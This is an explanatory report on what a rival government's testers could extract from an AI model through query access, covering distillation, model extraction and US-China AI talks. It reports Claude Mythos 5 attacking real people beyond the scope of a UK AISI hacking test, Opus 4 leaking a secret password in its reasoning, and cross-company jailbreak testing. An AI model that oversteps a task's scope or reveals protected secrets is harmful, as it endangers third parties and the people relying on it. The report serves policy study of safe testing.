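# What a rival government's testers could extract from an AI model through query access

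## Why rivals might test each other's models, and what could leave with the results

Governments and AI companies test advanced language models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user break into computer networks or build a weapon. The testers give a model questions and tasks, then judge from its answers how much it would help an attacker. Most of this work happens inside the company that made the model or between friendly states. In 2024, for example, the AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model.

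The case is harder when the testers work for a rival. Suppose a Chinese government team asks to test an American company's model to find out whether criminals could use it to attack Chinese hospitals. The company (the developer) could grant the team (the tester) query access, also called black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and receives outputs while the model stays on the developer's computers. American officials could also ask to test a Chinese model. Either way, the tester leaves with a large collection of outputs that it can use for more than judging the model's safety.

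Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons, including that some dangers cross borders and no state can manage them alone. A leading state may also share a safety technique because it is itself safer when its rival has the technique too. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. These early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

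Recent events have given both governments such motives. In July 2026, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

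### How a model turns a query into text

A language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, in which the program predicts the next piece of text in an enormous number of examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The finished weights can be stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model.

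Someone without the file can reach the model through an API, the interface through which software sends queries and gets answers. A query then goes through these steps:

1. Software cuts the input into tokens, units that are often words or parts of words. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of around 100,000 entries or more.
2. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, using the weights. The length of each list is the model's hidden dimension, typically several thousand in a large model.
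3. The model multiplies the final list by one more table of weights. The result is a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the logits.
4. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
5. Software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the process again for the next token.

If z_i is the logit of token i, softmax gives that token the probability

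p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "lock", "door" and "key", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A user of an ordinary chat product sees only the tokens picked in step 5. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are much more informative. In the toy case, "lock" is exp(1), or 2.72, times as likely as "door", and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1, the exact gap between the two logits. The probabilities determine only the gaps, because adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. A tester who receives only text has to estimate the probabilities by repeating the query and counting how often each token appears. A hundred repeats would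 give the probability of "lock" with a standard error of about five percentage points, and reducing that to half a point would take ten thousand.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem step by step before giving a final answer. The same loop produces the trace, one token at a time. Developers often hide the trace from users or show them a summary.

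### Three losses, and how they differ from theft of the weights

First, a tester could use a developer's model to improve the tester's own. In distillation, an engineer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones that keep much of a large model's skill, and a tester could do it with a rival's. The student gets better at the kinds of task the collected answers cover, but it does not become a copy of the teacher, so the number of answers and their subject matter are important. Tests for dangerous abilities are awkward because their most revealing answers concern the skills the developer least wants to pass on.

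Outputs can also reveal facts about the model's design and parameters, such as its hidden dimension, and in some conditions a tester can compute part of the weights. For this purpose, the form of the output matters more than its subject. An answer to a harmless question about cooking, if it includes probabilities, may be more useful than a page of expert prose about network intrusion. Researchers use the term "model extraction" for recovering a model's abilities, parameters or design from its outputs.

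Training data can also leak, because models store some passages of it closely enough to reproduce them. This is called memorisation. These passages might contain a private person's details, licensed text, or worked examples that the developer paid specialists to write.

These losses are all partial and accumulate query by query, whereas a thief who copies the model's weights gets the whole model at once. The thief can then train away its refusals and run it where the developer cannot log its use or shut it off. Weights are usually stolen through a break-in, a dishonest employee or careless storage, and a cap on queries prevents none of these. Press accounts also use "stealing" for distillation, which blurs the distinction. Granting query access does not hand over the weights. A test might still help an intruder, for instance by showing how the developer's systems fit together, but ordinary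 computer security has to deal with that danger whether or not a test takes place.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks on AI between the two governments are recent and limited. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. The governments held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

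The current round of US-China talks on AI began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The delegations discussed a protocol of best practices to keep hostile non-state groups from getting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On September 20, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place within the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

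Accounts of the September summit in Washington conflict because they were written at different times. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described two days of meetings that ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a standing dialogue and an incident notification channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side. The channel is therefore more than a proposal, though the announcements don't specify what counts as an incident or who must report it. The two governments also used different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the American text, which refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, with the Chinese text, which refers to AI.

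In November, in remarks prepared for a New York audience, Bessent said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments could exchange testing methods without either gaining access to the other's models. At the Shenzhen summit the following week, the presidents agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, by Bessent's account. Euronews covered the summit under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

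Neither the September announcements nor Bessent's reported remarks in November provide for one side's testers to query the other side's models. Such access would require far more trust than anything agreed so far. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the alert system does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to admit that they share vulnerabilities. Even this system may fail when it is needed. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two sides are also still arguing over distillation. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and Beijing called the charge groundless. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, thought the subject might come up at later meetings.

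### Why an equal exchange would be lopsided

Many leading Chinese models, including some from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. The strongest American models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. Customers can query them, but the weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. However, OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed.

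An American official can test an open-weight Chinese model without anyone's permission. The official's team can download the file, read every logit, train the model further to remove its refusals, and run as many queries as its hardware allows, all without the Chinese developer knowing. The developer also has little left to protect, because it gave away the model's abilities, design and parameters when it published the file. It may still hold back the training data, but anyone with the weights can search for memorised passages. A Chinese team testing a closed American model has none of these freedoms and must ask for any access beyond what a customer can buy.

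So a bargain that lets each side query the other's best models would be unfair, even though it sounds fair. The American government would gain little that it could not already get by downloading the Chinese models, while the American developer would expose a model whose abilities, design and data are still worth taking. The imbalance is greater because a student model learns most from a stronger teacher, and Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind at the cutting edge.

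The imbalance is smaller for unreleased models. Until a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, an American tester needs permission just as a Chinese one does. Testing is also more useful at that stage, because the weights can't be recalled once thousands of people have copied them. Bessent's phrase about testing models "before their release" fits this case best. Access can also be worthwhile even if one side loses more by it. If a Chinese team found that an American model would help attackers in some way its developer had missed, Americans would benefit from the discovery too. The imbalance does give the American side more reason to insist on limits, and the Chinese side more reason to suspect that the limits exist to hold it back. Beijing already objects to safety measures that could slow its efforts to catch up.

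### Why joint testing is harder than other cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to sort these worries. They identify four risks that a state takes when it works on AI safety with a rival:

- The work may push forward the abilities of AI systems everywhere, including harmful ones.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the state itself.
- It may expose secrets about some other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
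- It may give a hostile partner an opening to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) or misusing shared equipment.

Query access mainly poses the second risk, because an American model's answers could bring a Chinese model closer to it, with no matching gain for the American developer. The third risk applies to both sides. To test a model for help with cyberattacks, a Chinese team may have to ask questions that reveal what it knows about such attacks and which ones it fears, and the developer's logs would record them. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure test environments that keep the questions private.

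They then apply the four risks to four kinds of joint work, and judge verification and shared protocols easier for rivals than shared infrastructure or evaluation. Verification means checking an existing claim. An inspector might confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, which is a narrower task than finding out what the model learned from. The parties can restrict the check to facts that both already know, much as the Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly over one another with sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification can still leak information, since an inspector in a data centre may notice the security equipment. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, put existing shared knowledge into writing, and the parties can draft them without handling a model.

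Testers evaluate a model to discover something new. To find the most it can do, they use elicitation techniques, which draw out its best performance. The same techniques can make a rival's model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple addition to a prompt, raised scores on many tasks, and later went into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A good measure of a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to build a model with that ability.

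The ranking is a judgement based on the nature of each activity. The paper does not measure how much any joint test gave away, and it discusses sharing evaluation methods more than what a tester might do with the answers. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals against testing together. They consider it fairly safe to write a benchmark jointly, or to study less sensitive matters such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. They are more concerned when an exercise gives the partner privileged access to the models and to the systems that run the tests, because a hostile partner could compromise either. Query access lies between these cases because the tester reaches the model, but only through inputs and outputs that the developer can count, record and restrict.

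## Listing the access a test needs and what each kind exposes

A developer can let a tester see only a model's finished answers, or also the probabilities behind them or the full reasoning trace. It can also provide a version with weaker safeguards or an unreleased model, or let the tester train the model further. Each kind of access helps answer some test questions and adds to at least one of the three losses: copied ability, revealed design and leaked training data. It therefore makes sense to list the test questions first, then find the least access that would answer them.

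| Access | Test questions that need it | Copied ability | Revealed design and weights | Leaked training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final text only | Can the model do the dangerous task? Does it refuse? | Yes, on the subjects tested | Little, because the tester must estimate probabilities by repeating queries | Some, if a prompt draws out a memorised passage |
| Token probabilities | How close did the model come to answering differently? | More per query than text alone | The most of any form of output | Clues to whether a passage was in the training data |
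| Full reasoning traces | Why did the model act as it did? Could a monitor have caught it? | Much more, because a student can learn the steps as well as the answer | Little about the weights, but perhaps the developer's hidden instructions | More text, so more chances of a memorised passage |
| Safeguards reduced | What could an attacker do after getting round the safeguards? | The dangerous skills themselves | Little extra | More, if the safeguards included a filter for memorised text |
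| Unreleased model | Is the model safe to release? | Everything the chosen outputs allow, before customers can collect it | The same, for a design nobody outside has measured | The same, for newer data |
| Fine-tuning | Could further training remove refusals or bring out hidden skills? | More, if training removes refusals | Some, from the training results | More, if training makes the model recite |

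A developer can combine these kinds of access. It might offer an unreleased model but return only final text, or offer a public model with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible.

### Matching the access to the question

Most tests of dangerous ability need only the model's final text. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, the model tries to retrieve a protected piece of data (the flag) from a simulated network, and it either gets the flag or fails. When a model works as an agent, issuing commands as well as writing answers, the tester usually runs the software that carries out the commands and can record all of them. The record of a successful run is a worked example of an intrusion, which is more useful for training a student model than a single answer.

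Token probabilities mainly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in a thousand tries. A tester who receives only text would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once. With probabilities, a tester can learn from a single query how likely the model was to begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", if the API returns the probabilities of both words. This is only a rough guide to compliance, since a model can begin with "Sure" and then refuse. A tester with enough queries can usually do without probabilities, so a developer has good reason to withhold them unless the tester can name a measurement that requires them.

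Reasoning traces are harder to replace. In July 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why. They read the model's reasoning and found that it often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also questioned the model directly and found that it often attacked in situations where it had said an attack would harm real people. A tester could have made the second finding from final text and a log of commands, but the first required access to the reasoning.

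Testing whether an AI monitor would catch a misbehaving agent also requires access to the agent's reasoning traces. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI model to watch another, and that the monitoring model reads both the agent's actions and its reasoning text.

But a trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out. In one test, OpenAI (2025) put a password in the system message, a set of instructions that users of a finished product normally don't see, and told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to keep it secret. OpenAI then asked for a poem that would spell out the password. The model passed the test by declining and writing a poem about mushrooms instead, but its reasoning trace stated the password in full. Nothing leaked, because OpenAI had chosen the password itself. If the system message had contained the developer's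 confidential instructions, a tester with access to the trace could have read them.

Reducing the safeguards lets a tester determine whether a model that fails to produce working attack code lacks the ability or was held back by its safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and also runs separate software that blocks dangerous inputs and outputs. It can switch off that software for a tester without altering the model. To remove the trained refusals, it has to supply a differently trained version of the model, which exposes more. A tester also needs the safeguards switched on to check whether they work, so a thorough test may require two configurations.

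Answers from a model with reduced safeguards can be dangerous even if nobody uses them to train another model. Techzine (2025) reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, some OpenAI models gave detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. A rival government's testers would keep a record of similar answers.

Testers need access to an unreleased model if they want to influence the decision to release it. That access also shows a rival how good the next model is, which is worth knowing even if the testers collect nothing that could train a model to imitate it. With fine-tuning access, testers can find out what a determined user could turn the model into, but they can also change the model so that its later outputs reveal more.

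A Chinese team that wants to know whether criminals could use an American model to attack Chinese hospitals can start with the public model, its safeguards on, because most criminals use whatever is on sale. The team would record the text and commands the model produces. To find out what a criminal could do after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards), the team can write jailbreaks itself or ask the developer to relax the safeguards. Writing jailbreaks takes longer, and failure would prove little because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Relaxing the safeguards gives a clearer answer but exposes more. Neither approach requires token probabilities or reasoning traces, and the team needs an unreleased model only if it wants the answer before release.

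### Counting from what a paying customer can get

The table lists everything that each kind of access exposes, but paying customers can already get much of it. The exposure that matters in a decision about testing is what a tester would get that a paying customer of the same model would not. If customers can already buy final text, giving it to a tester reveals nothing new, even if the developer waives the fee.

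For a public model, a tester can therefore extract little more than a customer can. The difference comes from whatever the developer adds for the test, such as relaxed safeguards, unsummarised reasoning or a higher limit on queries. The tester's account could even expose less per query than a customer's, if the developer sells token probabilities to every API customer and the tester agrees to do without them. The developer also knows who the tester is, whereas a customer who wants to copy the model can use a false name.

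Ordinary customers have no access to an unreleased model or to one that the developer sells only to chosen partners, so everything a tester receives from such a model counts as exposure. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 with relaxed safeguards and restricted it to approved organisations in its Project Glasswing. A rival's tester who received Mythos 5.1 would gain both a model and a relaxed level of safeguards that the rival could not buy.

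If an unreleased model is going on sale soon, part of a tester's advantage over customers is only that the tester gets it earlier. AISI compared leading models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One month of early access to a closed model therefore gives a tester a head start of a seventh to a quarter of the current gap. The benefit is at most that, because the tester would need time to train a student model and the answers from a safety test cover only a few subjects. This limit doesn't apply to a model that never goes on general sale, because the tester's advantage over customers doesn't expire.

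The baseline can also change. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Anthropic's Fable 5, which essentially barred foreign users from both. While the restrictions lasted, the baseline for lawful foreign customers was zero, so any access given to a foreign tester would have counted in full as added exposure. A developer should work out the baseline for the date of the test and the tester's country, and decide whether to include access that a rival could obtain unlawfully through a customer elsewhere. If the rival already has such a route, leaving it out overstates what the test exposes.

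Customers also work under rules that a tester might escape. The big American developers forbid customers to distil their models, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described how the three companies share information to detect those who try. A safety test can look much like distillation because it sends large numbers of systematic queries from one account, so the developer may have to exempt the tester's account from automatic blocking. That exemption adds to the exposure even when the tester gets the same model and outputs as customers.

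### What government testers have received

AISI's access is the best documented of any government's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has tested leading models before release, but has no legal power to demand them and relies on the developers' goodwill. They credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

The July 2026 test of Mythos 5 shows how much access a trusted tester can get. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's cyber safeguards for general-release models were off. AISI had also given the model internet access, its standard practice at the time, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic decided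 whether to relax the safeguards, but AISI controlled the test environment, and much of the harm came through the internet connection. A developer that grants access for such a test therefore has to consider the tester's security as well as what the tester might copy. If a rival government had run the test, the two sides would also have had to settle who was responsible for an attack that an American model launched from the rival's computers.

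AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests live and reviewed its test design, and it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Live monitoring would also be useful in a test by a rival, but each side would want to do the monitoring itself.

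Even a close ally can lose access. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to the Financial Times report that Kelly summarised. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, and it prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Later in September, press reports suggested that AISI would not get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic, as Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes.

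In December AISI reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening in the models it had tested before release. But Britain is an American ally, and its institute does not build competing models. A Chinese team asking for access to an unreleased American model would be in a much weaker position.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's American counterpart. It does the same kind of work, so it may be among the American organisations that received Mythos 5.1. In 2025, OpenAI named both institutes as independent evaluators that could help standardise tests across companies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists among its partners a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI under a new name. CAISI needs a developer's consent mainly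 for closed American models. Since CAISI is also American, a developer that gives it access to these models is not helping a foreign competitor.

### When two competitors tested each other

The closest precedent for a test between rivals is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. The two companies compete for the same customers, so each had a commercial reason to learn from the other's outputs.

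OpenAI and Anthropic kept the access close to what customers could buy. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already public. OpenAI ran all its tests of Claude through a public API, usually with reasoning switched on. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it did not work with the API that best suited Anthropic's tools. The main difference from customer access was that both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that run outside the models. The refusals trained into the models stayed in place, and some tests were attempts to get round them.

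This was enough for each company to learn something useful about the other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts and were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's tests pointed to weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including a tendency to cooperate with misuse, and OpenAI said these largely matched its own research priorities. Access to the models' reasoning also helped the testers. In its reasoning, Opus 4 once identified an attempt to extract a password and stated that it would return an empty answer, but it then revealed the password. The final text alone would have shown the failure but not that the model had detected the attack.

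OpenAI warned against exact comparisons between its models and Anthropic's, partly because it had different access to Claude and knew its own models far better. A tester in that position may miss abilities that the developer's staff would know how to bring out. For a government that wants to learn the most a model could do for an attacker, a result from limited access is better read as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities.

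The testers exposed information too. For one set of tests, OpenAI's specialists had found sequences of messages that led OpenAI's own models to break their instructions. OpenAI then sent the same messages to Claude through Anthropic's API, so Anthropic could have learned which weaknesses OpenAI had found in OpenAI's models. A government tester would face the same problem if it sent questions based on secret knowledge of cyberattacks.

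Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use. Techzine reported that both companies said this was unrelated to the exchange. Anthropic could end the access but could not take back the outputs OpenAI already held.

### The agreement they did not sign

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a more formal arrangement, which The Information reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year to run a series of tests on each other's models and look for vulnerabilities or possible dangers. Each company would have had API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones. Both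 would have guaranteed not to keep the other's data from the tests.

The first of these limits matches the paying-customer baseline almost exactly. By leaving out unreleased models, the companies would have excluded the kind of access that most separates a tester from a customer. But neither could then have warned the other about a dangerous model before it went on sale.

The promise about data applies after the test. If "data" includes the models' answers, a tester that kept the promise would have no answers left to train a student on. But the developer would find this hard to check, because its logs record only which answers it sent, not whether the tester deleted its copies. A strict version would also make findings harder to support, because a tester that had deleted everything could not print passages of a model's reasoning as evidence, as OpenAI's 2025 report does with Claude's.

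Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes coverage saying that the companies had reached the contract stage before the deal was "abandoned for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests that they may have worried that a tester with query access could distil the model, or that a company that released a model after a rival's written warning might owe more if someone sued. Elon Musk, who had floated a similar idea, called the potential liability in such a case "enormous". Both motives are plausible, but Ehsan gives no evidence that either company acted on them.

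Rival governments would find the same terms harder to rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, so either could have sued the other in an American court for breaking a binding promise. An American developer would have much less chance of enforcing a judgment against a Chinese government team, and a Chinese developer would have similar difficulty with an American agency. Between rivals, choosing which outputs to provide is therefore a more reliable protection than a promise to delete them.

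## Estimating how much ability the test's outputs could transfer

A developer can protect its model by choosing which outputs testers receive, but how well this works depends on what a rival could do with those outputs. Engineers distil models in three main ways, training a student model on a teacher model's probabilities, its text, or its judgments of the student's work. Researchers have measured how much students improve from a given number of examples, so a developer can compare a planned test with those experiments.

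### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name. They pointed out that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers are informative. A model that recognises a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than it gives "carrot". A student trained on those numbers learns which things resemble each other. When the teacher is confident, however, the numbers are too close to zero to affect training much. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them with a setting called temperature, T:

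p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. In the earlier example of "lock", "door" and "key", a more confident teacher might have logits of 4.6, 1.4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. At T = 3 they become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, the same softened values as in a worked example in *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015). At this temperature, the student gets a clear signal that "door" is a better wrong answer than "key".

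Training then goes as follows:

1. The engineer sends the teacher a prompt and records its softened probabilities, p_i, for the next token.
2. The student processes the same prompt and produces its own probabilities, q_i, at the same temperature.
3. A program computes the loss, −Σ_i p_i ln q_i, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.
4. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with the next token or prompt. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

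A tester can compute softened probabilities from the ordinary ones an API returns by raising each to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the API returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, the result is approximate. If it returns only text, the tester has to estimate the probabilities through repeated queries, which usually makes this form of distillation too expensive.

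Hinton and colleagues tested the method on networks that read handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a small one made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After a simple correction to how readily the small network output "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, despite having been trained without any. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried information about what a 3 looks like.

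A network that chooses among ten digits is very different from a language model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that testers who receive probabilities learn only about the subjects they asked about.

### Learning from the teacher's text

A tester who receives only text can train the student to reproduce it. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes this as the usual method when engineers can only sample a teacher's outputs. They collect questions, record the teacher's answer to each, discard or edit some of the answers, and fine-tune the student on the rest. The loss for one answer is

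−Σ_t ln P(y_t | question, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where y_t is the answer's token number t and P is the probability the student gave it. If the teacher wrote "lock" and the student had given "lock" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it would add only 0.11. The student learns nothing directly about "door" or "key", so each token teaches less than a full set of probabilities would.

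This form of distillation works with any text output, including reasoning traces and records of agents' runs. The student model learns from these records which command to issue after each response from the computer.

### Using the teacher as a grader

The teacher can also help by judging the student's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. The student answers a question more than once, the teacher picks the better answer, and the engineer trains the student to produce more answers like it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large example in which the company used its own models. Its engineers paired candidate answers to the same question and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare them. They ran each comparison four times, shuffling the order because a model's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. Producing the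 66,000 pairs they kept took at least 264,000 verdicts. The engineers then used these pairs to train a separate grader that could score new answers without further help from DeepSeek-V3.

Final text is enough for using the model as a grader, because a verdict can be a single word or number. Verdicts are most valuable for work that would otherwise need an expert to judge, such as a laboratory plan, and less so for capture-the-flag exercises, which can be scored automatically. Testers measuring a model's abilities seldom need it to grade other answers, so a developer that finds many grading requests in its logs should ask why.

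A more detailed form of grading requires token probabilities. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the student writes each piece of a task, the teacher accepts or corrects it, and the student then trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. A tester could do this with a closed model only if the developer returned probabilities for text the student wrote.

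### What the experiments measured

Early results suggested that imitating a model's text broadly achieved little, but that imitating it on a narrow task worked much better. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights on roughly 100,000 ChatGPT outputs from public sources. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge, the larger model's score fell from 20% to 15%. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and layout but not its knowledge. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers that resembled the test, the larger model scored 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%.

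Those students were weak by later standards, and ChatGPT's answers came without reasoning traces. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) improved on both. It fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion weights, on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning traces and answers from a Google Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems for strong high-school mathematicians, the student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%. The student reached 56.7% when a program inserted the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop reasoning.

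Muennighoff and colleagues took more from the teacher than the 1,000 examples they used to train the student. They first collected Gemini traces for about 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 that were difficult and varied, partly using the length of the traces. A tester limited to 1,000 queries could not make the same selection. When they picked 1,000 examples at random from the good-quality ones, the student reached only 36.7%.

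DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller ones using about 800,000 samples. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes a set of the same size, used in R1's own training, that combined the best of many candidate answers with material that needed no reasoning. The distilled student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it could generate and discard as many answers as it liked.

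*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose the questions, answers and teacher model. It then trained a student model with 7 billion weights on 1.2 million examples, which more than doubled the student's average score on 12 benchmarks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, trained Qwen3-32B on records of 100,000 runs in which the Chinese model GLM-4.7, acting as an agent, typed commands to carry out software and computer-administration tasks.

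| Experiment | Student | What it learned from | Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, broad | LLaMA 13B | About 100,000 answers, no traces | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 |
| Gudibande and colleagues, narrow | LLaMA 13B | 6,000 short answers | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 selected traces | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
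| DeepSeek-AI | Qwen2.5-32B | About 800,000 samples | AIME 2024 | 26.7 (see below) | 72.6 |
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million traces | Average of 12 | 24.0 | 55.3 |
| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 agent runs | Average of 7 | 22.8 | 44.8 |

DeepSeek's starting score is only a guide, because it belongs to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek started from the plain one.

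The AIME results are also less precise than they look. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model that scored from 60.0% to 80.0% on the 2024 contest. The gain that Muennighoff and colleagues found is easier to believe because their student model also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

### Whether a small sample is enough

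Muennighoff and colleagues doubt that 1,000 examples taught their student to reason. They suggest that it had seen a great deal of reasoning during its original training, and that fine-tuning activated an ability it already had. Results from another dataset support this view. Bespoke Labs, an American company, trained two students on 17,000 distilled examples. The 32-billion-weight student scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, while the 7-billion-weight student scored 14.3%, slightly below the 15.0% that Guha and colleagues report for the same kind of model before training. Different teams measured the scores, but measurement differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two students.

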